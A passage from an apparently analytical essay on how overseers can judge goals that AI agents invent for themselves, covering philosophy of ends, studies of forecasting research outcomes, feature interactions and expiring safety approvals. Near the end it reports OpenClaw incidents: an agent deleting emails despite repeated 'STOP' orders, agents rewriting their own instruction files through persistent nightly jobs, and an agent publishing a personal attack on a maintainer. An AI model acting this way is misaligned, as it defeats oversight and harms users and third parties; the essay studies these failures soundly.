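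Other philosophers hold that people can reason about ends. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means rather than ends, and the title of Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) reverses his remark. Some decisions do seem to be about ends. A person deciding whether to move abroad for work or stay near an ailing parent, for example, knows how to do either and has to decide which to give up. In *Ends in deliberation*, Richardson (1994) also argues that people can deliberate about ends, but acknowledges several obstacles. Ends are closely tied to motivation in a way that ordinary beliefs are not, and they conflict, so people have to decide which should take priority.

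In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson proposes making an end more specific so that it fits better with one's other ends. "Be kind to strangers" might become "help people who have asked for help", which respects their time and privacy. The kindness agents did roughly this, but four days late. The school's governors could do it too, perhaps by allowing the notation but reserving some lessons for novels.

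Richardson extends the method to ultimate ends, but it helps less when the end is entirely new. The governors' existing ends already fit together reasonably well, and any new end that takes up time or attention will make the fit worse. If they judge only by fit, they will tend to reject anything that competes with what they already value. They could revise their old ends to make room for the notation, but they could justify that only if they had some reason to think the notation was worth it.

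### Judging a goal by what people want

The governors could instead ask the parents, which most people would regard as fair and which works well enough for familiar goals. But a person's preference is only as reliable as their understanding of what they are being asked about. Fehige proposes that something is dear to a person if they would be pleased on fully representing it to themselves, and that a pleasant reaction to the words alone does not count. By this definition, a survey about "random acts of kindness" would have measured very little, because nearly everyone likes the phrase, while the actual emails pleased one recipient and enraged another.

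The parents can't even form a proper preference about the notation. They know what it is to love a novel, so they can picture what their children would lose, but they can't picture the gain because they have no idea what it is like to think in the notation. Their answers will lean towards refusal because of what they happen to be familiar with.

The philosopher L. A. Paul studied personal choices with this structure in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone who has never had a child cannot know what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. They can't decide by estimating how much they would enjoy it, because they would gain both the experience and the preferences for judging it only after choosing. Paul suggests that a person may still choose the new life to discover what it is like and who they will become. A governor cannot use that answer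 so easily, because the governor would be choosing for other people's children.

Perhaps the governors should ask what people would want after careful thought with all the relevant information, rather than what they want now. Philosophers call this an ideal preference theory. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend such theories as a promising basis for the ethics of very advanced AI. The standard deals well with the kindness emails, because anyone who thought for a few minutes about how busy strangers would receive machine-written praise could have seen the problem without settling any deep disagreement about values.

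The notation is harder to judge, because people can't fully inform themselves about it without learning it, and learning it changes them. Fehige discusses a related case, in which a person is enthusiastic about something only because of a drug. That enthusiasm seems not to count, and one remedy is to ask what the person would feel when calm and sober. With the notation, it is unclear which state counts as sober. The pupils will say they were educated, while their parents may think the lessons worked like a drug, and both could reflect calmly and honestly for years and still disagree.

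Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) gives a more hopeful account of how people come to value new things. A student may take a music class without yet loving classical music, because they want to become someone who does. Callard argues that the student can act rationally on a reason they know they only partly grasp. If she is right, people can try things they don't yet appreciate, rather than rejecting them all, and learn enough to see whether the promised value begins to appear.

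Even so, the music student has help that the governors lack. Teachers and listeners who have loved this music for decades can tell the student that it is worth the effort, and they can recognise when a student is improving. Nobody has that kind of experience with the notation. Only the agent that invented it claims to appreciate it, and that agent is seeking more pupils. A small trial with volunteers would produce some experienced users, but the parents would have the same worry about their testimony, because the notation would already have changed them.

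### Judging a goal by the harm it does

An overseer may not need to see any value in a goal to permit it, and could simply check that nobody gets hurt. This is the most practical of the standards and the most tolerant, since it would let an agent draw figures on the ground forever even if nobody saw the point. It also matches what people usually mean by "harmless".

To judge whether a goal is harmless, people have to agree on what counts as harm, and they disagreed even about the kindness emails. Willison thought it wrong to waste the time of people who had nothing to do with the experiment. Binksmith expected the wasted time to be minimal, which is surely right for any single email. Pike objected that companies he saw as damaging the planet and society had let their machines thank him for making software simpler. They all knew that an unwanted email had arrived, and no further fact about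 it would settle whether to measure the harm by the time wasted or by the insult Pike felt.

On a common philosophical definition, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This doesn't settle whether the notation is harmful, because the governors still have to decide whether a pupil who no longer cares for songs but loves the notation is worse off. The pupil has lost something precious by the parents' values, but nothing important by the pupil's own later values. To decide, the governors would have to go back to present preferences or to what people would endorse on reflection, and neither of those settled the matter.

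An agent's use of resources also makes it hard to judge whether its goal is harmless. Bostrom's sand-counting agent might injure nobody but use electricity that a hospital could have used. An overseer who counts every such loss as harm would reject almost every goal, but one who ignores these losses would let an agent with a pointless goal keep taking more resources, as long as each step is small enough.

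The standard is still useful. Poisoning, theft and fraud are harmful by nearly any account, and an overseer who reliably stopped goals that led to them would do most of what people want from oversight. The standard fails for goals that change what people care about, because the people affected may have no shared way to judge what they have lost.

### What evolution would have rejected

Human history contains an example of new final goals that turned out well, at least according to the people who hold them. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask what biological evolution would look like if someone had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. They distinguish between the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the process, and the agent incentives that the resulting creatures actually pursue. Evolution's explicit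 incentive was to survive and reproduce. Desires such as hunger and lust were rough proxies that led human ancestors to do so.

Once people began to reason about their own desires, they invented birth control and pursued goals that do little or nothing to increase the number of their descendants. An overseer who judged each new human goal by its effect on reproduction would have rejected a vow of celibacy and considered a life devoted to mathematics a waste of resources. Ecoffet and colleagues list creativity, love and justice among the things that a society that maximized reproduction would have "optimized away as inefficient". They argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond the reproductive incentive that produced them.

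If that is right, a strict overseer can apply their standard correctly and still make an enormous mistake, because they may reject worthwhile values that the standard is too narrow to include. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the search for open-ended systems may be fundamentally in tension with the usual AI safety aim of tying an AI's incentives closely to what people want.

One serious reply is that evolution's overseer would have been right by its own standards. An overseer charged with maximising reproduction should have stopped birth control, and knowing that people would later be glad of it would not have consoled that overseer. People call the outcome a success because they hold the values that prevailed, just as the school's former pupils will be grateful for the notation. Human overseers of AI are now in the same position, and many of them fear a future whose inhabitants are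 perfectly satisfied with it but care about nothing that people care about today.

The example is also selective, because it leaves out the harmful departures from reproduction that arose alongside love and justice. Ecoffet and colleagues themselves point out that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does, because desires that once kept people alive cause harm in a new environment. An overseer who approved every departure from reproduction would have approved these too, and would have needed another standard to distinguish them from the good ones.

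There would be a standard for judging unfamiliar goals if some values were correct whoever held them, a view called moral realism. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if moral realism is true, an open-ended search may be more likely to produce agents that reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. Bostrom is less optimistic because an agent could be very good at planning and prediction but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, or could grasp them and not care. An overseer would still have to work out whether the agent had discovered a real value or adopted an odd one.

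Human overseers differ from evolution in two ways. Evolution has no interests, so nobody lost anything when people stopped maximising their number of descendants, but overseers and the people they protect can lose a great deal. That favours caution. Overseers can also revise their standards when they see what those standards let through, as the village's staff did the day after Pike received his email, and that favours experiment. But Pike complained because the email had not changed his values. If a goal slowly changes the values of the people it affects, as the notation would, there may be nobody left who wants to complain.

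## How well can people and AI models predict what a new goal will lead to?

The AI Village's staff knew their agents but still misjudged the reaction to the kindness emails. An overseer has less to go on when nobody has pursued the goal before. No published study appears to have tested how well people or models predict what agent-invented goals will lead to, so we don't know how often such an overseer would be right.

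Research proposals are the closest case with good measurements. Like an invented goal, a proposal describes something nobody has done, and a reviewer has to judge it before anyone knows the result. Researchers can then carry out the proposal and compare the result with the reviewer's prediction. These studies measure whether a project succeeds, not whether it does harm, so a proposal for a more effective computer virus could score well. Harm is probably harder to predict, because an overseer first has to think of what might go wrong, while a reviewer already knows which result to predict. Both have to predict what will happen when someone carries out a plan, so poor predictions about research proposals are a bad sign for oversight.

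### Research ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers named the topics they preferred, and each received a random idea from those topics without learning who had written it. They each spent about 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the test data but had to keep the central method.

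Experts had already scored the written proposals on a ten-point scale. Once the projects were finished, 58 experts scored them, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
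| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure. After execution, their effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas. The AI ideas finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects the final difference is not statistically significant. It becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent, so counting each project once is the better analysis. The larger fall for the AI ideas is significant, and that comparison already counts each idea only once.

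Reviewers could not tell which human ideas would work, even though the average score for those ideas held steady. Si and colleagues calculated the correlation between the scores given before and after the ideas were carried out, which is 1 if the early scores predict the later ones perfectly along a rising line and 0 if they don't help to predict them. For effectiveness, it was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas it was -0.32, so the proposals that excited reviewers most at first tended to score lower later. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about twenty ideas, and disagreement among reviewers pushes them towards zero. Still, there is no sign of useful foresight in them. An overseer has to approve goals one at a time, so predicting the average correctly would not be enough.

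The reviewers' comments help explain the failure. Many early reviewers assumed that a method would work and judged the idea on that basis. One wrote that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", the idea would make a solid paper. Reviewers of the finished projects complained about weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the early reviewers had hardly considered.

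Some ideas also changed when people carried them out. A reviewer was impressed that one AI proposal included ratings by native speakers of many languages. The researcher who carried it out had a language model rate the results instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Another AI proposal included an experiment on a dataset that does not exist. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the main result.

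An overseer can make the same mistake with an invented goal by asking only whether achieving it would be good, and not what the agent will do if part of the plan turns out to be impossible.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, whose ideas may work much better when carried out. But the human reviewers could not tell which human ideas would work well either, and better AI ideas would not fix that.

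### Choosing the better of two ideas

Scoring a single idea is difficult partly because reviewers use the scale differently. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses an easier task: given descriptions of two methods and a set of tests, predict which method will win on more of the tests. The methods might be, for example, two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training.

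Twenty-five experts, working in groups of five on topics they knew, judged 45 pairs of ideas from published papers. The majority verdict was right for 48.9% of the pairs, which is about chance. Even the best expert on each topic, picked in hindsight, averaged only 60%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each answer, so this tested quick judgement, but an overseer with a long queue of goals might not have more time.

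Wen and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The trained model was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. When the losing idea was the more mathematical one, its mathematics often misled the experts but not the trained model. Models without this training did no better than guessing.

The trained model then judged 33 comparisons based on unpublished projects, about half of them proposed by an AI agent. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

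The training seems to help much less outside the field it covered. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to pick the better of two ideas about language processing. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They counted an answer as right only if the model picked the same idea again when the order was reversed, so random guessing would score 25%. On other subjects, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, every model they tested scored below 50%, and the best trained model led GPT-5 by only about three percentage points.

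That is still well above chance. But a goal that nobody foresaw is probably outside the forecaster's experience too, so the lower figure is a better guide to how well a model would predict what such a goal will lead to.

Mule and colleagues also tried to train models to explain their choices. One of these models began giving empty reasons, such as that one idea was more recent when neither description contained a date. Its accuracy was still about 71%, so an overseer could not have used its explanations to tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

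### Knowing when a prediction is reliable

Forecasters who are often wrong can still be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question described what the scientists did and measured, and asked for the result. Experts in the relevant subfields were right about 20% of the time, and fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%. Two-fifths of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing would have scored roughly 10%.

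The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their predictions were correct about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. An overseer who could similarly tell when their predictions were reliable could approve the goals they understood and ask for a trial of the rest.

The models were right about as often on questions they considered predictable as on questions they considered unpredictable. But they did better on questions that experts considered predictable. People might therefore help by judging when to rely on a model's forecast, even if they could not make the forecast themselves.

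If the experts' accuracy rose steadily from 5% to 80% and averaged 20%, they can have given the top rating to at most about a fifth of their answers. An overseer in the same position would have to admit that they did not know what most goals would lead to. The experts had also spent years learning which results in their subfield are predictable, and nobody has had that practice with invented goals.

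Background facts that experts had collected raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. The models in this test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and newer ones may judge their own limits better.

### How large will the effect be?

An overseer also has to predict how large the effects will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict how large the effects of changes to a computer program would be (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*).

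Bansal and colleagues wrote a working program for each of eight old data-science competitions. Three language models then proposed changes to the programs and carried them out. For half the ideas, the researchers asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse, so that there would be enough failures to study. The forecasters saw the program, its score and the proposed change, including the new code, and predicted the new score. Of 288 ideas, 269 gave usable results. Because the competitions used different scoring systems, the researchers measured each change in score in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes in that competition.

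Their results can be pictured as a graph with one dot for each idea, where the horizontal position is the actual change, the height is the predicted change, and a straight line is fitted to the dots. R² measures how tightly the dots cluster around the line. It is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for, from 0 if it accounts for none to 1 if every dot lies on it. The slope is how much the line's predicted change rises when the actual change rises by one unit. A forecaster who always predicted exactly half the true change would have an R² of 1 and a slope of 0.5, since they would rank the ideas perfectly but underestimate the size of every change.

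The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49 and predicted the right direction 82% of the time. Its slope was 0.61, so when an idea changed the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2σ on average. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and a slope of 0.21. Results also varied between competitions, and the R² for Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.39 for identifying dog breeds to 0.94 for classifying toxic comments.

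Even an R² of 0.49 is useful for choosing what to try. Suppose a model ranks a batch of ideas and someone carries out only the top one. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the gain from that idea, measured from the average idea, is on average √R² of the gain from the best idea:

expected gain of the chosen idea = √R² × gain of the best idea

The correlation between predictions and outcomes equals √R², so an idea whose prediction is k standard deviations above average will, on average, have an outcome √R² × k standard deviations above average. In a batch of a given size, the highest prediction and the highest outcome are about the same number of standard deviations above their own averages. Choosing the idea with the highest prediction therefore gives, on average, about √R² times the gain from choosing the idea with the best outcome.

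For Opus 5.5, √0.49 is 0.7. If the average idea would raise a score by 2 points and the best by 12, following Opus 5.5's picks would gain 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 points on average, compared with about 5.6 for Kimi K3's picks and 2 for picking at random.

Missing the worst goal could do damage that an overseer can't undo, which is more serious than the few points a researcher loses by missing the best idea. Suppose forecasts understated harm in the same way, and an overseer stopped every goal with a predicted harm above 1.5σ. Goals that caused a harm of 2σ would have an average forecast of 1.2σ, so most of them would probably get through. In one of the competitions, the proposed change made a plant-identification program less certain of its answers during training. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would lower the score slightly, by 0.31σ, but the score fell by 1.16σ. Kimi K3 predicted a very slight improvement.

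Multiplying every forecast by about 1.6 to correct for this would make the forecasts worse. A sensible forecaster who is unsure whether an effect will be large or small predicts something in between, so their forecasts will be too low for the cases that turn out to be extreme. This uncertainty causes some of the flat slope.

The slope of the line that predicts forecasts from outcomes, multiplied by the slope of the line that predicts outcomes from forecasts, equals R². For Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49 and the first slope is 0.61, so the second is about 0.8. When one of its forecasts is 1σ higher than another, the outcome is on average only about 0.8σ higher. Its forecasts are therefore slightly too extreme if used without adjustment, even though the largest effects still exceed what it predicted for them.

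An overseer who fears a rare disaster should therefore ask how likely an extreme outcome is, instead of asking for a single best guess. Bansal and colleagues asked only for single numbers, so their results can't show how well models would estimate that likelihood. The √R² formula would not help either, because it relies on bell curves, which make extreme outcomes very rare. Harms may not follow a bell curve, and a few disasters could outweigh thousands of minor problems.

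The bias also differs between subjects, so no single correction would work for every kind of goal. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, used GPT-4 to forecast 469 effects from survey experiments in the United States. It was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but it consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Its accuracy is encouraging for goals whose consequences depend on how people react, though answering a survey is different from finding an unwanted email.

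Vague goals also make prediction harder. When Bansal and colleagues had two models separately carry out the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result. Some of the other eight left choices open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. A goal such as "make something meaningful" leaves far more open, so even a perfect forecaster would need to know how the agent was going to interpret it.

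The researchers found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas. Models gave their own ideas almost exactly the same ratings as other models gave them. However, their forecasts had no consequences in the experiment. An agent seeking an overseer's approval for its goal might have a reason to make its forecast look better.

### Better forecasts, mostly for familiar ideas

AI models seem to be improving at this kind of prediction. The untrained models that Wen and colleagues tested in 2025 could only guess, but the best current models are clearly better than chance on related tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked older and newer models to predict the results of 1,173 machine-learning experiments. The average error has fallen steadily since GPT-4 Turbo. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive forecast, which assumes that the next score will equal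 the last one, and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

Records of similar experiments can improve a model's predictions more than switching to a better model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models records of earlier experiments and asked them to predict the results of new ones. Records from the same setting raised the rank correlation, which is 1 when all the results are predicted in the right order, from 0.51 to 0.77 on average. Records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. In a comparison of thirteen models in one setting, the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them.

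Research agents can already save time with such forecasts. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent write fifteen candidate programs at each step, while a model chose which one to run. The agent then took about 15 hours to reach the score it had otherwise reached in 24. Its final score improved further when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. An overseer could also use pilots, provided the pilots themselves were safe.

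Foster and colleagues asked the model to rank candidates because they had found models unreliable at forecasting results. Ranking is enough for an agent choosing the best of fifteen programs, and it could help an overseer decide which goals to examine first. But the overseer also needs to know whether a goal is safe enough to allow, and a ranking can't show that, because one goal would come first even if all fifteen were dangerous.

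The improvement also comes largely from familiar ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted with the existing literature, and it found no truly new component in any of them. Most adjusted or combined known methods. Their forecasting test drew on the same pool of work, so it can't measure how accurately the models would predict the results of a truly new method.

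Past experiments that look similar can even mislead. In one case from Wang and colleagues, a simple statistical method used past experiments with a training technique to predict that a variant of it would help. The variant did harm because the program already used that technique. A language model with no records of past experiments predicted the loss almost exactly, presumably because it could tell from the program's description that the technique was already in use.

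Forecasts can also get worse as an agent builds on its own work. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly propose a change to a program, test it and keep it if the score improves. Three models judged which of two proposed changes was better, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the changes was swapped. Early on, 82.8% of verdicts were right. Once the agent had accumulated three or more successful changes, only 56.9% were right, yet the models gave verdicts more often, a pattern the paper calls the "confidence cliff".

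Showing the models a few similar past attempts, and whether each had worked, restored late accuracy to 83.5%. The models also withheld a verdict more often. The agent in this process kept improving one program by one fixed measure, so its history contained plenty of relevant attempts. An agent that keeps inventing different goals would also have a long archive, but much less of it might be relevant to the next goal.

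## What happens when a new goal joins those already approved?

An overseer can judge each goal correctly in isolation and still approve a harmful combination. Suppose an agent helps run a community centre. In March it proposes to collect unsold chicken sandwiches from a café each evening, keep them in the centre's spare fridge and give them away at lunch the next day. The overseer checks that the fridge works and approves. In May the agent proposes to cut the electricity bill by switching off idle appliances overnight. The overseer thinks of lamps and heaters, and approves that too. The agent could then switch off the spare fridge and give away chicken that had been left warm overnight.

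The agent now switches the fridge off at ten every evening and on again at seven. The sandwiches are cold again by lunchtime, so nobody suspects anything until people fall ill. Neither goal alone would have made anyone ill, because the agent stocks the fridge for the first and switches it off for the second. Since the agent has both goals, it might spot the problem, but only if it thinks about sandwiches while planning how to save electricity.

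If the overseer compares the goals with one another, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Twenty approved goals make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible selections of any size, from none of the goals to all twenty. At ten minutes each, checking the pairs would take about 32 hours, and checking every selection would take about 20 years without a break. A twenty-first goal adds only 20 pairs but doubles the number of selections.

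If an agent pursues all twenty goals at once, an overseer could in principle examine only that combination, but few people can think about twenty goals together. The combination may also change from week to week as the agent drops some goals and returns to others.

### How engineers deal with combinations

Software engineers have studied a similar problem, called feature interaction, for decades. A feature is a unit of what a program does, such as forwarding a message. In the definition used in *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011), features interact when combining them produces new behaviour that engineers could not easily deduce from each feature alone.

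The standard example is a phone line with both call forwarding and call waiting. When the line is busy, call forwarding can send a new call elsewhere, while call waiting alerts the person on the line to it. Each feature works well alone, but together they conflict over how to handle the same call. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) attributes most individual cases to weak specifications that did not anticipate the interaction. A goal written as a single sentence is a very weak specification. The paper considers the general problem much bigger than these individual cases, however.

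*Feature-Aware Verification* gives the example of an email program that decrypts Alice's encrypted message to Bob and automatically forwards it to Carol. If Bob has no encryption key for Carol, the program may send her the message as plain text. The forwarding feature does its job, but its developers built it independently of encryption.

*Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) treats three tasks as central to building such systems: detecting interactions, isolating the features responsible and resolving the conflict. To detect an interaction, engineers establish that an effect needs more than one feature. At the community centre, the illness needs both goals, because it would stop if the agent gave up either one. With twenty goals, someone would also have to isolate these two from the other eighteen. The centre could then resolve the conflict by leaving the fridge on overnight.

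Most combinations of features do not matter. Pairs account for most known interactions, according to *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021), and engineers very rarely find a three-way interaction that they could not have detected by checking pairs. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) offers the explanation that features influence each other through things they share, such as a variable that one sets and another reads. If three features interact, the first might share one variable with the second, and the second might share another with the third, so checking pairs will reveal both links. Features that only read the same variable do not interact through it. Engineers can therefore test the combinations with the most suspicious links first.

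An overseer could do something similar by listing what each goal needs and what it changes, then checking only the pairs where one goal changes something the other needs. The sandwich goal needs a cold fridge, and the electricity goal changes whether the fridge is on. If 15 of the 190 pairs overlapped like this, checking them would take two and a half hours instead of 32.

Listing what an agent's goals share is harder than listing what software features share. Engineers can use a tool to find shared variables in a program's code, but the 2019 analysis leaves out interactions through files and databases outside the program. An agent's goals often interact through external things such as shared folders, bank accounts and fridges, so the overseer has to identify these links without a tool. The agent may also later find a new way to save electricity that affects something nobody listed. All of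 its goals draw on the same time, memory and money, so no two are completely separate. The reassuring findings about pairs come from software with fixed features, and they may not hold for invented goals.

Similar warnings appear in the literature on open-ended AI. Hughes and colleagues argue that people and AI systems working together could cause unforeseen problems even if every part were safe. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same argument about agents, models and tools that each serve human values on their own. Both are position papers without measurements, so the experience of software engineers is stronger evidence that such problems occur.

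### How long does an approval last?

An overseer approves a goal based on the other goals, tools and instructions the agent has at the time, so a later change in any of them can make the approval wrong. The sandwich goal, for example, was safe in March but had become dangerous by May, although its wording had not changed.

Sheth and colleagues argue that approvals of open-ended systems are especially likely to go out of date. They start from Hughes and colleagues' formal definition of open-endedness, in which a system produces a sequence of artifacts, X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on. These could be drawings, programs or goals. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and builds a model to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly that model predicts the artifact that appears at a later time T, and E[ ] means the average over whatever is random in the system. The system is open-ended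 for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is an even later time T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and any two earlier times t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that an observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict later. The second means that an observer who has watched for longer can predict the same future artifact better. Hughes and colleagues use a television to explain why both are necessary. A viewer soon learns everything there is to know about random static, so it stops being novel. If someone keeps switching the set to random, unrelated channels, there is always something new, but earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

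A random walk meets both conditions. Every minute, a walker tosses a coin and takes one pace left or right along an endless beach. An observer predicts the walker's position, and the loss is the square of the error in paces. The best prediction is the last position the observer saw, which gives an average loss of T − t. An observer who stops watching at minute 10 has an average loss of 10 for minute 20 and 20 for minute 30, which satisfies novelty. Watching until minute 15 reduces the average loss for minute 20 to 5, which satisfies learnability.

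Sheth and colleagues add harm to this framework. They write A for an artifact and define its estimated risk as

R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t]

Here A_t′ is the artifact that will appear at time t′, h(A_t′) is the harm it does, which is zero or more, and M_t is the observer's model after seeing everything up to time t. R_t(A_t′) is therefore the average harm the observer expects, given what they know at time t. The observer accepts an artifact if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

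R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and invents a new growing experiment every day. A failed experiment kills $1,000 worth of plants, and the overseer will accept an expected loss of up to $50 per experiment, so ε = 50. On day 10, the overseer estimates a 1% chance that the day 11 experiment will fail and a 10% chance that the day 70 experiment will. The expected losses are R_10(A_11) = 0.01 × 1,000 = $10 and R_10(A_70) = 0.10 × 1,000 = $100. Only the day 11 experiment is within the $50 limit, so one certificate can't cover both.

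Both estimates use M_10, so the overseer could have worked out on day 10 that the approval should not last until day 70. If the estimated risk rose steadily from 1% to 10% between the two experiments, it would cross the $50 threshold just after day 37, and the overseer could set that as the expiry date. The formula doesn't cover the worse case, in which the overseer estimates a low risk for day 70 and is wrong.

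Novelty also does not imply harm. The walker can wander along the beach forever without hurting anyone, and the greenhouse agent could keep inventing unpredictable but harmless flower arrangements. The risk grows only if the unfamiliar artifacts include dangerous ones, which the definition of novelty does not require. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in a second version of their condition, which replaces harm with a measure of how far an artifact departs from human values. They note that this version does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a notion of human values. An overseer would have to supply that notion, which is difficult when a goal may change what people value.

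A certificate can also become outdated for a system that isn't open-ended. A car can pass an inspection today and have unsafe brakes in three years, which is why inspection certificates expire. But mechanics know that brakes wear out and roughly how fast. With an open-ended agent, an overseer may not know what to inspect or how long to wait before inspecting it again.

### Lost and rewritten instructions

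Sheth and colleagues support their argument with two cases involving OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work as an always-on agent on a person's own computer. In the first, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. In her account, which Willison quotes, this had worked well on a "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent condenses its earlier messages to free up working memory, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

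The agent began deleting emails. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tested the agent safely for weeks and that she called her error a "rookie mistake".

Yue was not certain of the cause. She wrote in a later post that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

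The agent was working on a task that Yue had given it, so this is weak evidence about invented goals. The real inbox was larger than the test one but not especially novel. The case does show that an approval can depend on a condition that the agent may lose, here "ask first". Weeks of testing didn't reveal the problem because the test inbox had not triggered the compaction.

In the second case, an OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, the file that describes its character and how it should behave. Its behaviour drifted, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues cite only a post by the vendor CrewClaw for this, so the details are uncertain.

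Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the instruction files are plain text that the agent can edit. OpenClaw inserts one of these files, SOUL.md, into the model's prompt before the model starts work, so a change made at night can affect everything the agent does the next day.

People can also install this behaviour on purpose. ClawHub's *Self-Improving Agent v3* describes an add-on with a nightly job that rewrites the agent's instruction files with new lessons. At the start of each session, the agent checks that the job still exists and recreates it if it is missing. ClawHub, the registry that lists such add-ons, flagged this one as suspicious. In its audit of another add-on, *Openclaw Soul*, ClawHub warns that the agent may keep changing its behaviour without the user reviewing every change. CrewClaw's story could have involved an add-on like these, so it doesn't show that the agent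 itself thought of editing its own files.

In a better-documented case, an anonymous operator asked an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun to find and fix bugs in scientific software. When Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used Python library, rejected its code, the agent published a long personal attack on him. Shambaugh's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes the agent's SOUL.md. The file contained the line "Don't stand down", an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was, and a request to tell the user about any changes. Because that safeguard was in the same file, the agent could edit it too.

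The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and another combative line were added to the file or changed. Shambaugh thought there was a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, and suspected that the operator had written some of the file and the agent had added to it. He put the chance that the operator had directed the attack at 20%, and the chance that a person had posed as an AI at 5%. If the explanation Shambaugh considered most likely is right, the operator approved a harmless goal but only loosely monitored the instructions that determined how the agent would pursue it.

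Agents don't always rewrite themselves when they can. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user found that an OpenClaw agent had left most of its SOUL.md unchanged and added only a short section on what it had learned. When the user asked why, the agent said it did not yet have enough experience to rewrite the fundamental parts. Nobody knows which outcome is more common. *Agents of Chaos* notes that there is little evidence about how such agents fail in practice.

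### Can an overseer keep up?

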